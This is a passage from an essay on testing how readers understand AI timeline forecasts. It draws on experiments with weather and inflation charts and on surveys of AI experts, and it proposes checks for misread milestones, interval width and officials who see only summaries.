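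Some experiments vary other things that readers might see. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four readings, including a vivid near-term scenario and a news article that mentioned no catastrophe. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), a trial registered in June, compares videos about technology in general replacing or assisting workers, and separately varies whether the questions mention AI. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026), another registered trial, studies how beliefs about AI progress affect decisions about learning. It may be more relevant, but its design is not yet public.

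A test of formats should also include a question about something the forecast doesn't mention. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), employers who learned how easily AI could automate the work of tax advisors and auditors also raised their estimates for tax clerks. Someone who reads "2032" for one AI milestone may likewise change their dates for all the others.

### What may not carry over from weather and inflation

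People can check weather forecasts every day, and the bus passengers studied by Fernandes and colleagues got forty rounds of practice. In the inflation experiment by McMahon and colleagues, the fan chart's main benefit appeared only after people had seen a forecast miss. An AI milestone happens only once, possibly decades after the forecast. A publisher could let test readers practice on forecasts of benchmark scores that resolve within months, but real readers won't have had that practice.

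Everyone agrees on what a temperature is, but a reader of an AI forecast can remember the right range and attach it to the wrong milestone, as the 69-year gap between the forecasts for automating tasks and automating occupations shows. A test can check for this by describing a few imaginary systems and asking whether each would meet the milestone. If a reader accepts a chatbot that handles most office email as "AI able to do every desk job", they have misunderstood the forecast even if they recall the dates correctly.

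The ranges are also much wider. An inflation fan usually spans a few percentage points, while the invented forecast's 80% interval spans almost 17 years. The publisher can test whether readers of an AI forecast use the width more than van der Bles and colleagues' participants did by giving some readers an interval half as wide. If both groups choose the same date for the ministry to be ready, they aren't using the width.

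Battiston and colleagues found that people were more affected by a statement about AI when it went against their initial beliefs. This suggests that readers won't simply keep whichever end of a forecast range suits them. But most of the public has little at stake in a particular date. Investors and campaigners may behave differently, because some of them want AI to arrive early or late more than most people want inflation to be 3%. The publisher should ask people what they expect before showing them the forecast, then check whether those who hoped for an early date drop the late one.

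Finally, participants in chart experiments look at the chart, while an official may see only a two-line summary of it. Some officials do read the original. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes US Vice President JD Vance telling an interviewer that he "actually read the paper", apparently meaning *AI 2027*. For officials who see only a summary, the publisher should test that summary rather than the chart, even if somebody else wrote it.
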